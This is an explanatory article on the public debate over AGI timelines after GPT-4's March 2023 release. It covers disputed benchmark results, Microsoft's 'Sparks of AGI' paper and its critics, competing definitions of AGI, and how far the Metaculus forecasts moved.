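# The debate over AGI timelines after GPT-4, March to May 2023

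## GPT-4's release and the dispute over the pace of progress

Between March and May 2023, researchers, forecasters and amateur observers argued in public over how close AI had come to artificial general intelligence, and how soon AGI would arrive. The American company OpenAI prompted the argument by releasing its GPT-4 model on 14 March. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, and on Metaculus, where users forecast future events.

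Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed definition more precise than that, and people in the debate often meant different things by the term. A timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over when AGI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. For example, a timeline might include a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. In conversation, people usually quote only the median, here 2045, and call a timeline short if that date is near.

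GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and its developers adjust the network to reduce the loss, a measure of how far off these predictions are. In *GPT-4*, a post on LessWrong, the pseudonymous blogger Robert_AIZI (2023) explained that this narrow training produces broad abilities because answering a factual question is also a way of completing a text, so a model has to learn facts to predict text well. OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The three had nearly the same design and differed mostly in size. An intermediate model, GPT-3.5, became the basis of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-4 came three years after GPT-3, while the earlier versions had been released a year apart.

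### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) consists largely of test scores. The company tested the model on exams written for people and on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing AI systems. The best known of these benchmarks, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
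|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
| SAT reading and writing | 670 of 800, 87th | 710 of 800, 93rd |
| SAT mathematics | 590 of 800, 70th | 700 of 800, 89th |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6, 54th | 4 of 6, 54th |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |

GPT-4's gains were uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, noted in *AI #4* (2023) that it had improved greatly in some areas and little in others, singling out school exams in English as the area where it kept struggling. OpenAI warned that the model still made up facts and made simple reasoning errors, and acknowledged in its announcement that the difference from GPT-3.5 in casual conversation "can be subtle".

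GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training computation and the make-up of its training data. It did describe one result that mattered to forecasters. Its engineers fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to small models, where C is training computation, L is the loss and c is the part of the loss that more computation cannot remove. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, even though the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI could also predict the pass rate on part of a set of programming problems, but other abilities remained hard to predict.

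The most widely repeated figure, GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, was also the weakest. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had given no source for the percentile, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish any. A chart for the February sitting in Illinois gives a figure near 90, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than other test-takers. On the July chart, the same score is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and about the 45th among those who passed. On the essay half alone, GPT-4 was at the 15th percentile among those who passed. Martínez reran the multiple-choice half and got practically the same accuracy as the original testers (75.6% against 75.7%), but had doubts about how they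 had graded the essays.

Martínez posted the first version of the correction on 18 May 2023, in the same spring as the debate. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who had run the original test rejected it. Their objection does not justify the original comparison with a typical candidate, since it is hard to see why a group made up mostly of people resitting the exam should be the standard. GPT-4 still improved on GPT-3.5. Martínez estimated that the older model stood at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, which makes the gain 60 percentile points rather than the 80 OpenAI had reported.

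### What people had expected

Forecasters had been making predictions about GPT-4 for months. In December 2022 Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, estimated that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Partly inspired by Barnett, Stephen McAleese (2023), in *GPT-4 Predictions*, tried to estimate the size of the step from what outsiders knew about computing power. GPT-3 had taken some 200 times the computation of GPT-2, and McAleese guessed that GPT-4 would take only about 20 times that of GPT-3. An equally large step therefore seemed unlikely, unless GPT-4 gained abilities that nobody could predict from the loss or crossed some threshold of usefulness. McAleese predicted that GPT-4 would score 78.9% on the MMLU benchmark, but it scored 86.4%. The forecast implied an error rate of 21.1%, about one and a half times the actual rate of 13.6%.

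Nostalgebraist (2022), a pseudonymous writer on language models, thought it frivolous to guess at GPT-4's particular abilities, because abilities appear in no sensible order as models grow. GPT-3, for example, had become a skilled translator before it could do simple arithmetic. *gpt-4 prediction* instead forecast that GPT-4 "won't be very useful": for at least a year after its commercial release, businesses would buy it for roughly the same jobs as GPT-3 and in roughly the same amounts. Nostalgebraist argued that LLMs were held back because nobody knew how to use them, which a larger model would not fix, and that OpenAI was a fine research laboratory that sold its research with hardly any product around it. Nostalgebraist deliberately left the terms of the prediction loose but offered one outside check. OpenAI was projecting dramatic revenue growth for 2023 and 2024, and either that projection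 or the prediction would come true, but not both.

Barnett was measuring progress in overall capability, McAleese in loss and test accuracy, and nostalgebraist in practical use. People arguing about the pace of progress after GPT-4's release also confused these different kinds of progress.

### Had progress slowed?

On 15 March, a day after GPT-4's release, Robert_AIZI published a post whose first of three main conclusions was that capabilities progress was continuing without slowing. A commenter, hold_my_fish, disagreed, pointing out that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had taken one year and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had taken three. At a constant pace, the second step should have been about three times as big as the first. If Barnett was right that the two steps were equal, progress had slowed to a third of its former speed.

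The argument depends more on its "if" than on the dates. Barnett's figure was a forecast, and hold_my_fish admitted that there was not enough information to check it, offering only a personal impression that the later step was about the same size as the earlier one or smaller. Counting from the end of training moves GPT-4's date about seven months earlier, but GPT-3 was also ready before its release, so the second interval is still well over two years.

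Asked how one might measure this more objectively, hold_my_fish conceded much of the point, saying that someone who cared about the bar exam, where the models had gone from the 10th percentile to the 90th, would be justified in seeing an acceleration. That is right if GPT-3 did no better than GPT-3.5. Because a percentile cannot fall below zero, all the models up to GPT-3.5 would then have gained at most ten points in total, and the next one gained eighty. Martínez's figures show a similar pattern, with two points followed by sixty. But part of the jump comes from the way human candidates' scores cluster. By Martínez's estimates for first-time takers, going from a score of 220 to 300 lifts a candidate from the 3rd percentile to the 64th, while the next 70 points add only 35 percentiles.

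In the reply, hold_my_fish made the more general point that two measures can disagree about whether progress is speeding up even if they always rank the models in the same order. The published numbers support this. McAleese's table gives estimated losses of 2.58 for GPT-2, 2.00 for GPT-3 and (as a forecast) 1.87 for GPT-4, and an MMLU score of 43.9% for GPT-3. It has no MMLU score for GPT-2, so the comparison below assumes that GPT-2 would have scored no higher than the 25% expected from guessing.

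| Measure | GPT-2 to GPT-3, one year | GPT-3 to GPT-4, three years | Later yearly pace against earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in estimated loss | 0.58 | 0.13 | about a thirteenth |
| Rise in MMLU score | 18.9 points | 42.5 points | about three quarters |
| Cut in MMLU errors, per year | 25% | 38% | about one and a half times |

The last two rows use the same test results, but progress slowed a little when measured by the gain in correct answers and sped up when measured by the proportional drop in errors. Both measures are valid. An anonymous commenter in the thread preferred to look at errors, because a system that fails one time in ten needs half the supervision of one that fails one time in five, and at some point it becomes reliable enough to do low-stakes work unsupervised. The loss, which OpenAI trains the model to reduce, gives the most pessimistic picture. Mowshowitz noted that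 each mark on the horizontal axis of OpenAI's own curve represented a hundredfold increase in computation, and doubted that more computation alone would achieve much beyond GPT-4.

Robert_AIZI answered that loss is the wrong thing to watch. People care about whether an AI is smarter than a human, or how much economic work it can do, and these may depend on the loss in a very non-linear way. A small improvement near a threshold could matter more than a large one far from it. The anonymous commenter gave an extreme example with invented numbers. In it, GPT-4 would need $5 billion of computing to design its successor, while human researchers could do it for $2 billion, but GPT-5 could design the next model for $2 billion when humans would need $3 billion. A modest gain in ability would then turn a process that dies out into one that sustains itself. Nobody in the thread had evidence of where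 such a threshold might lie.

Robert_AIZI also withdrew the original wording, saying that "without hitting a wall" would have been better than "without slowing". hold_my_fish agreed that performance had not levelled off. That claim depends much less on the choice of measure, but it is also much weaker, and people with long timelines could accept it as easily as people with short ones. Robert_AIZI admitted judging the pace in the original claim by "how many years do I feel like we have left until AGI", a number that kept falling. This reasoning is circular if the pace of progress is then used to support the timeline. As hold_my_fish pointed out, it also measures surprise more than speed. Judged by surprise, hold_my_fish's own verdict was mixed. GPT-4 came two years later than the yearly pace of 2019 and 2020 had suggested, but it was close to what Barnett's estimate had suggested. Nathan Lambert,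 a machine-learning researcher, similarly wrote in Interconnects' *GPT4* that many of the predictions had come true and that the model was a smaller step than ChatGPT.

### Why GPT-4 took three years

In the same thread, Gwern Branwen, a widely read independent writer on AI who posts as gwern, was puzzled that GPT-4 did not seem to reflect three years of work by so many good researchers. Gwern found it easy to explain why no GPT-4 appeared in 2020 or early 2021, since OpenAI was busy turning GPT-3 into a product and had no real competition. But the model finished training in August 2022 after what sounded like about six months, so OpenAI could hardly have begun training it before February of that year. And GPT-4 looked like the obvious next step that someone might have predicted in May 2020, just after GPT-3 came out. It seemed to use the same methods at a much larger scale, with images added.

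Gwern had earlier supposed that OpenAI was planning something much grander, but dropped the idea after seeing GPT-4. Gwern's remaining guesses were that a major advance lay behind the details OpenAI had refused to publish, or that the company had put a lot of effort into a failed project, perhaps a "mixture of experts" model, in which only some parts of the network process any given piece of text. Other commenters proposed more mundane explanations. dr_s mentioned the pandemic, while granting that programmers had suffered less from it than most. sairjy argued that OpenAI had changed from a research company into an engineering one and had first needed to build systems for serving customers and for training with a hundred times GPT-3's computation.

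The engineering explanation has the best evidence. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had spent two years rebuilding all its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, and that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a "test run" of the system. That work explains the late start. It is a weaker explanation for the apparent lack of new ideas, the other half of gwern's puzzle, because a company can build a computer and do research at the same time.

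The cause of the delay mattered for timelines. If OpenAI had spent the time building infrastructure, it would not have to pay for that again. sairjy therefore expected a new GPT every year or so from then on, which would make the three-year gap a poor guide to the future. If OpenAI was hiding an advance, outsiders were underestimating its progress. If a project had failed, the simple recipe still worked and the clever alternative did not. Nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was true, because OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's design nor the amount of computation used to train it.

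## Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 was an early AGI, and the objections

When GPT-4 came out, a Microsoft team led by the machine-learning theorist Sébastien Bubeck had already used it for six months while working to integrate it with the Bing search engine, according to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release, the team published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper arguing that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. They had tested an early, text-only version that OpenAI had not yet adjusted for public release. Like others outside OpenAI, they did not know exactly what was in its training data.

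Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the claim. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the paper at length, joked about the conflict of interest, and The Decoder, a news site, called the paper good publicity for GPT-4.

### What the paper claimed

The first version of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists. They described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The paper used tasks meant to cover these abilities, with coding and mathematics to test reasoning and abstract thought, and games and tools to test planning and learning.

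In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, Bender and Hanna (2025), two critics of the AI industry, traced the definition of intelligence in Microsoft's paper to a newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book which argued that racial groups differ in intelligence, mostly for genetic reasons. When they told Bubeck, he and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition. Bender and Hanna consider the whole idea of general intelligence racist. The definition's origin does not affect whether GPT-4 has the abilities it lists. Their more relevant objection is that Microsoft's paper drew on no psychology or neuroscience to say what general intelligence consists of, so it had no scale for measuring how much GPT-4 had.

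The replacement definition was similar. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quoted it in May as describing systems with broad capabilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, "at or above human-level". The authors also limited their claim, writing in a passage quoted by The Decoder that progress towards AGI did not mean that GPT-4 was perfect, came close to doing anything a human can do, or had goals of its own.

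In an interview for Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck accepted the host's description of GPT-4 as a "lowercase" AGI and said that it lacked memory and learning. Each session started from nothing, so a user who explained a new programming tool one day would have to explain it again the next. He thought it would deserve the capital letters if it had both. GPT-4 therefore lacked one of the abilities in the paper's own definition, learning from experience, and the paper reported that it was poor at another, planning.

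### Why the authors avoided benchmarks

Bubeck distrusted exams because they were designed for people. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon interview it outscored every human user of the website that hosted it. But such interviews don't test whether a candidate can remember what happened the day before, because interviewers assume that people can.

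Benchmarks for AI had a different problem, contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data. This inflates the score because the model may be reproducing answers from that data. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench suite of tests to check whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had been trained on all of BIG-bench, but this shows only that its training data included some text containing the code. He also said that all the benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4, which was an exaggeration given its poor result on the AMC 10.

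Bubeck's last reason was that many interesting tasks have no single right answer. If a benchmark scores a model's film review by comparing it with one a person wrote, the model may lose points for writing a better review.

The team therefore wrote its own questions and judged the answers. Bubeck's favourite was asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The drawing was crude but had the horn, the tail and the legs. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, and he took the result as a sign that the model had the concept of a unicorn.

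Mowshowitz thought the method amounted to "look at all these tasks GPT-4 did well on", and that the authors had set out to argue a case rather than explore a question. Mowshowitz accepted advocacy as long as the paper reported limitations, which it does throughout, with a whole section on failures of planning. Even so, readers cannot calculate a success rate from the examples, because the authors had no rule for picking tasks before they saw the answers.

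### The demonstrations

In an early example in the paper, GPT-4 was asked to prove, as a rhyming poem, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, because the proof must appear many times in the training data and the model only had to put it into verse. This would be a weaker form of contamination, in which the training data contains both the proof and rhyming poems but may not contain the finished answer. Mowshowitz suggested that getting the model to write a poem that does not rhyme would be a harder test.

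The team asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, a puzzle that became better known after the *New York Times* wrote about the paper in May. Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, told the *Times* that he had gone from scepticism to frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear". Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quoted the end of GPT-4's answer, in which the nail stands on the bottle cap with its flat end down and its point up. The plan is sensible, but GPT-4 wrongly explained that the nail's sharp tip would stop it from rolling or sliding off the bottle, even though the tip points up and doesn't touch the cap.

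To test tool use, the researchers told GPT-4 that it could call functions by writing their names, such as SEARCH for a web search or CALC for a calculation, and it did so at suitable moments. Bubeck said it could even use a newly invented tool from a description in ordinary English. Mowshowitz pointed out that the test was leading, since a model that predicts text will probably mention a function it has just read about. The researchers also got mixed results when they supplied functions that worked backwards. In one example GPT-4 used them as if they were the normal versions, but in another it reported the reversal as an error.

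The evidence on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people are thinking, was the most impressionistic. Bubeck mentioned a paper that put ChatGPT at about the level of a seven-year-old, and said he could not tell GPT-4 from an adult. He had consulted it during an argument with his wife and learned something from the answer. Mowshowitz was also impressed, and thought GPT-4's ideas for persuading people to get a Covid vaccine were far better than what the American authorities had done. These opinions are based on a few conversations, on subjects where the training data probably included plenty of good advice.

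### Planning ahead or showing the working

The most informative example was a sum:

116 × 114 + 178 × 157 = 41,170

GPT-4 was unreliable when it had to give the answer straight away. When it was prompted to write down all the intermediate steps first, its accuracy rose to 100% for numbers between 1 and 40, and 90% for numbers between 1 and 200.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" argued that GPT-4 could not plan ahead, probably because it produces text one word at a time. Mowshowitz suggested instead that GPT-4 had nowhere to do its working except in the text it wrote, so it could not carry out any step it did not write down.

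Mowshowitz's reading fits the sum better. The problem plainly takes two multiplications and an addition, so it requires no planning, but the model does have to keep track of intermediate results. The paper's reading fits some of its other examples. In one, GPT-4 had to write a poem whose first and last lines used the same words in reverse order, so it needed to choose the first line with the last in mind. It failed, though Mowshowitz suspected that the instruction to reverse the words had confused it. In another, Bubeck gave the model an equation and asked which single digit to change to get a different result. A person would try the digits in turn, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random and then made further mistakes in justifying it, because the wrong answer was now part of the text it was continuing.

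Later work counts against the explanation in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, examined the internal workings of one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers expected the model to write verse without planning ahead, but found that before it began the second line of a couplet, it had already activated the concept of a rhyming word, "rabbit". When they suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". To add 36 and 59, it ran two calculations in parallel, one for the approximate total and the other for the last digit, without writing either down. GPT-4 may have had neither ability, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also writes one word at a time, so writing that way does not by itself rule out planning. The addition result also counts against Mowshowitz's reading, if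 it means that such models can take no unwritten steps at all. A limit on the number of unwritten steps would still explain GPT-4's results.

### Grading by eye

A dispute in the comments on Mowshowitz's review showed how hard it was to judge GPT-4's work. The paper printed a proof by GPT-4 and called it correct, but a commenter called it wrong and quoted the step that looked like nonsense. The proof concerned a function g and two numbers x and y for which g(x) + g(y) is at most 2xy. In the case where g(x) is greater than x², GPT-4 stated that g(y) must be less than y², since otherwise g(x) + g(y) would be greater than 2xy. It did not explain why the sum would be greater.

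Other readers supplied the missing lines. The square of any real number is at least zero, so (x − y)² ≥ 0, and therefore x² + y² ≥ 2xy. If g(x) > x² and g(y) ≥ y², then

g(x) + g(y) > x² + y² ≥ 2xy,

which contradicts the starting condition. GPT-4's step was valid. The commenter withdrew "incorrect" and settled on "incomplete", adding that if a person had written the proof, one would wonder whether they understood the reasoning or were skipping a step they didn't know how to do.

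A teacher can ask a student to explain an unclear step, but the authors and the commenter had only the written argument. They reached opposite verdicts because they filled in different amounts of it themselves. Graders can also wrongly accept a flawed proof. The commenter recalled a sample proof from Minerva, an earlier Google model, which graders had marked correct although it stated that the square of a real number is positive, which is false for zero. The commenter suggested setting each problem in two versions, one true and one slightly altered to be false, and asking the model to prove the statement or find a counterexample. A model that had merely learned what proofs look like would then "prove" false statements. The commenter had no such doubts about formal proofs, which a computer checks line by line.

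### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, responded within days. He called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and its central claim silly, because the claim was open to any interpretation. He wrote that a calculator, Siri or the 1960s chatbot Eliza might equally be an early and incomplete AGI.

The calculator is a poor example because the paper's definition requires breadth, which a calculator lacks. But Marcus was right that "early" and "incomplete" make the claim very hard to refute. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" reported that GPT-4 planned badly, made up facts and could not learn from one day to the next, but it didn't treat these failures as evidence against its claim or describe any result that would count against it.

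Marcus's more serious objection was that the training data was secret. The most important test of a model is whether it can generalise, meaning solve problems unlike those it trained on, and outsiders cannot tell which problems those are without seeing the data. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had told Marcus that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to the training data. If so, a problem might no longer be new to the model once somebody had tried it.

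Bubeck argued that training on varied data helps a network generalise because it forces the network to find principles that apply widely. His group had trained one small network on systems of equations with three variables, and another on the same equations plus the text of Wikipedia. The first failed on systems with four or five variables, while the second solved them. He guessed that GPT-4 had become intelligent because it could not otherwise have made sense of so much varied text. He called this a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to sort out. The experiment makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it cannot show that GPT-4 solved any particular problem without having seen a similar one.

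Marcus went too far in writing that the claim "literally cannot be tested". Testers who cannot see the training data can still write questions that are certain not to be in it. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* describes how mathematicians have since done this by giving LLMs lemmas, the small results that make up a larger proof, from their own unpublished papers before posting the papers anywhere online. The research group Epoch AI commissioned a set of new problems, and the best of several earlier LLMs solved less than 2% of them, according to Scientific American. Those models had answered many familiar questions correctly, so the low score supports Marcus's suspicion of familiar tests. OpenAI's later model o4-mini did far better.

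Marcus had also written *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* when the model came out, judging it quantitatively but not qualitatively better than its predecessors, with truthfulness and reliability still unsolved. A reader who otherwise praised his criticism of the Microsoft paper replied that reliability was never part of the definition of AGI, because AGI means human-level and ordinary people are often wrong. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak similarly called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because on short intellectual tasks it almost always did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager.

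This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but a weaker one to anyone who demands human levels of reliability, which vary by task. Bubeck himself said that GPT-4 could solve olympiad problems and then make elementary-school mistakes in adding two numbers. A person who could solve olympiad problems would very rarely make such mistakes, so GPT-4's successes were a worse guide to its other abilities than a person's would be. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that the paper showed interesting phenomena but also made "some really over-the-top claims", which Ringer worried would encourage people to trust deeply flawed systems.

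### Facts and definitions

Experiments can answer some of the disputed questions, such as how often GPT-4 could solve new problems and whether its trouble with planning came from predicting one word at a time. But two people who agreed about every example in the paper could still disagree over whether GPT-4 was an AGI if they defined the term differently. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* compared several definitions and found that OpenAI's was the only one to mention economic value and the only one to require a system to outperform people instead of matching them. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* described a later scale from Google DeepMind, which rates ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" but does not specify which tasks to test.

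| Definition | What it requires | GPT-4 in spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck's team | Broad abilities, including planning and learning from experience, at human level or above | In part |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better than people at most economically valuable work | No |
| DeepMind's "emerging AGI" | At least equal to an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes, if it rates as ChatGPT does |
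| Bubeck's "uppercase" AGI | GPT-4's abilities plus memory and continued learning | No |

Some scientists reject the question of whether GPT-4 was an AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly. She concluded that the term is little more than a marketing slogan. Bubeck partly agreed, since he thought it a mistake to expect an AGI to cope with every environment when people can't do so either, but he concluded that the standard for general intelligence should be lower.

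### The claim returns in 2026

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two other academics made a stronger claim about newer models in *Nature*. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that current LLMs are already AGI, not just an "early" or "incomplete" version of it. They started from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and removed requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection and mastery of every field. As Johnson explained in an article for the University of California, they sorted the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They wrote that current models had reached the first two and that few humans reach the third. GPT-4 in 2023, with its uneven mathematics,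 would have struggled to reach the second.

The Microsoft researchers judged GPT-4 as we judge each other, by what it does. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent. This is logically correct, so how a system arrives at its answers is relevant evidence. Contamination raises the same problem in practice, because a model that has seen the test is partly looking up the answers.

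Vannacci (2026) went further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*. Vannacci argued that we know LLMs work by statistically predicting text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. No machine could pass this test, since every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, and people would fail it too once neuroscience had explained the brain. The claim that we know how LLMs work is also doubtful, because "predicting text" describes only what a network learned to do. Anthropic's researchers had to search inside the network to find out how it did this, and their guess about how it produced rhymes was wrong.

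Marcus also replied in *Nature*, with two colleagues. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that AGI originally meant flexible, robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that those now announcing its arrival had weakened the definition. They cited an experiment in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed on the final rating, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This is better evidence than a list of mistakes because it compares the models with people on the same task. The three also played down LLM proofs of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep.

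Bubeck had proposed a mathematical test himself in March 2023. He told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people did not know how to prove, and that once a system could, there would be "just no ambiguity". He thought this was plausible but was not sure it would happen. He imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof would be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and he wondered whether people would be satisfied if nobody could understand the concepts in it.

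A very similar case occurred in November 2026 with another company's model. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that a mathematician named Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and that Lean's maintainers had announced their "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code and still lacks a complete explanation for human readers, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

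The problem is well known, and no earlier proof existed for a model to memorise. But a proof cannot show whether a system has the other things that Marcus and his colleagues found missing, such as lasting goals and sound judgement when evidence is thin, because these are separate from mathematical ability. Credit for the proof is also open to argument. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) had predicted that experts would find it hard to agree on what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI. The Lean announcement called the work "Alpöge's proof" and congratulated him.

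## What the Metaculus forecasts measured and how far they moved

Two Metaculus questions set out a test for AGI, so people who disagreed about what the term means could still make forecasts. People in the spring 2023 debate cited those forecasts as a sign of how fast expectations were changing.

Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast. When a question asks for a date, each user enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus combines each user's current forecast into one community distribution, and the commonly quoted date is its median. Recent forecasts count more, with each weighted in proportion to e^√n, where n is its position when the forecasts are ordered from oldest to newest. The weak AGI question had 747 forecasters in spring 2023, and by this formula the latest 40 would carry more than half the weight. The median can therefore move quickly after a big news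 story, even if most forecasters have not revised their answers.

Metaculus users earn scores for accuracy and stake no money, so the site is not a prediction market. They are scored only after a question resolves, and the two AGI questions can stay open until the end of the 22nd century.

### The two tests

In January 2020, Anthony (2020) asked when someone would publicly announce a weakly general AI system, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The strong AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August. The weak criteria below come from a reprint of the first question, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The strong criteria come from a copy of the second on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

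| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust Winograd Schema Challenge | 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
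| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The test is adversarial if the judge asks questions designed to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with common sense.

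Both questions require a single "unified" system, which must be able to explain its answer to a test question or report its progress in the game. Combining four specialised programs would not count. A question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, or if its developers credibly state that it can meet the criteria. If people dispute a claim about weak AGI, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. The official date is when the system first became public, even if the judgement comes later.

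GPT-4 met some of these conditions and came close on others. Its SAT mathematics score was high enough, but nobody outside OpenAI could check how many SAT exams were in its training data. It was within four points of the threshold on both MMLU and Winogrande, the weak question's example of a Winograd test. OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% on Winogrande.

### How far the forecasts fell

On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) reported that the Metaculus community expected weak AGI in a little over two years and strong AGI in about ten. Leong found this concerning and wondered whether the forecast was the "fire alarm" for AGI, a signal that would finally make people act. Ben Pace replied that it obviously was not, since most governments had never heard of Metaculus.

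The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported median Metaculus forecasts of January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for strong AGI. The article appeared that spring, after 22 March, since it mentions the Microsoft paper released that day. About a year earlier the medians had been October 2042 and mid-2057, so the weak AGI date had moved almost 17 years closer and the strong AGI date about 26.

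Leong's round numbers imply dates of roughly mid-2025 for the weak question and 2033 for the strong one. The first is about half a year earlier than The Decoder's figure, and the second is more than a year later. Some of that is rounding, and a difference of a few months between two readings of these questions doesn't mean much.

Leong also posted the figures on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers questioned their value. One asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied that the forecast applied only to the question's specific criteria, regardless of its title. David Mathers added that these criteria are technical benchmarks that matter little in themselves, but that people presume they go along with abilities they care about, such as automating scientific research. That presumption is weak for the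 Atari game and the model car, because a system could transform office work without being able to handle either.

Another reader, Guy Raveh, thought Metaculus forecasts about AI were no more reliable than chance. Vasco Grilo partly supported this with Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A year before resolution, the community scored 0.145 on questions of all kinds but 0.254 on AI questions. The AI figure rests on only 13 questions, and a separate Metaculus forecast that gave more weight to users with good records scored 0.107 on the same set. Only one AI question had been open for at least three years, so the site had almost no record on forecasts as distant as these.

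### Whether GPT-4 caused the fall

Most of the fall in the strong AGI forecast came before GPT-4. In the comments on Leong's LessWrong post, Gabe M plotted the forecast's history, and gwern saw an upside-down V: the expected date drifted later throughout 2021, then turned sharply around December and dropped "like a stone". gwern could not think of a cause in that month. If the turn had come in February 2022 or later, the candidates would have included the language models Chinchilla and PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2.

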